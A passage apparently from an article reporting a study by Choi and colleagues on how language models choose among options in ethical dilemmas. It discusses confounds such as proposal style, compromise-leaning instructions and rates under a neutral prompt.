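The two rows cover different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the only cause. But people chose the added options about equally often in both sets, which makes it less likely that one set called for compromise more. The models may have chosen GPT-5's proposals more often because of their style, or because they were clearer and more specific. The average gap was almost as large for the other models, so it wasn't just GPT-5 favouring its own work.

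The instructions also encouraged compromise, because the models were asked to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When Choi and colleagues replaced these instructions with a neutral request, all 12 models they retested chose the added options less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 66.1% to 53.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 65.5% to 64.2%. Under the neutral request, the rates still ranged from 39% to 64%.

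A forced choice between the original two courses can still show which one a model prefers, but not whether it would recommend either. In this test, the models often preferred something else.
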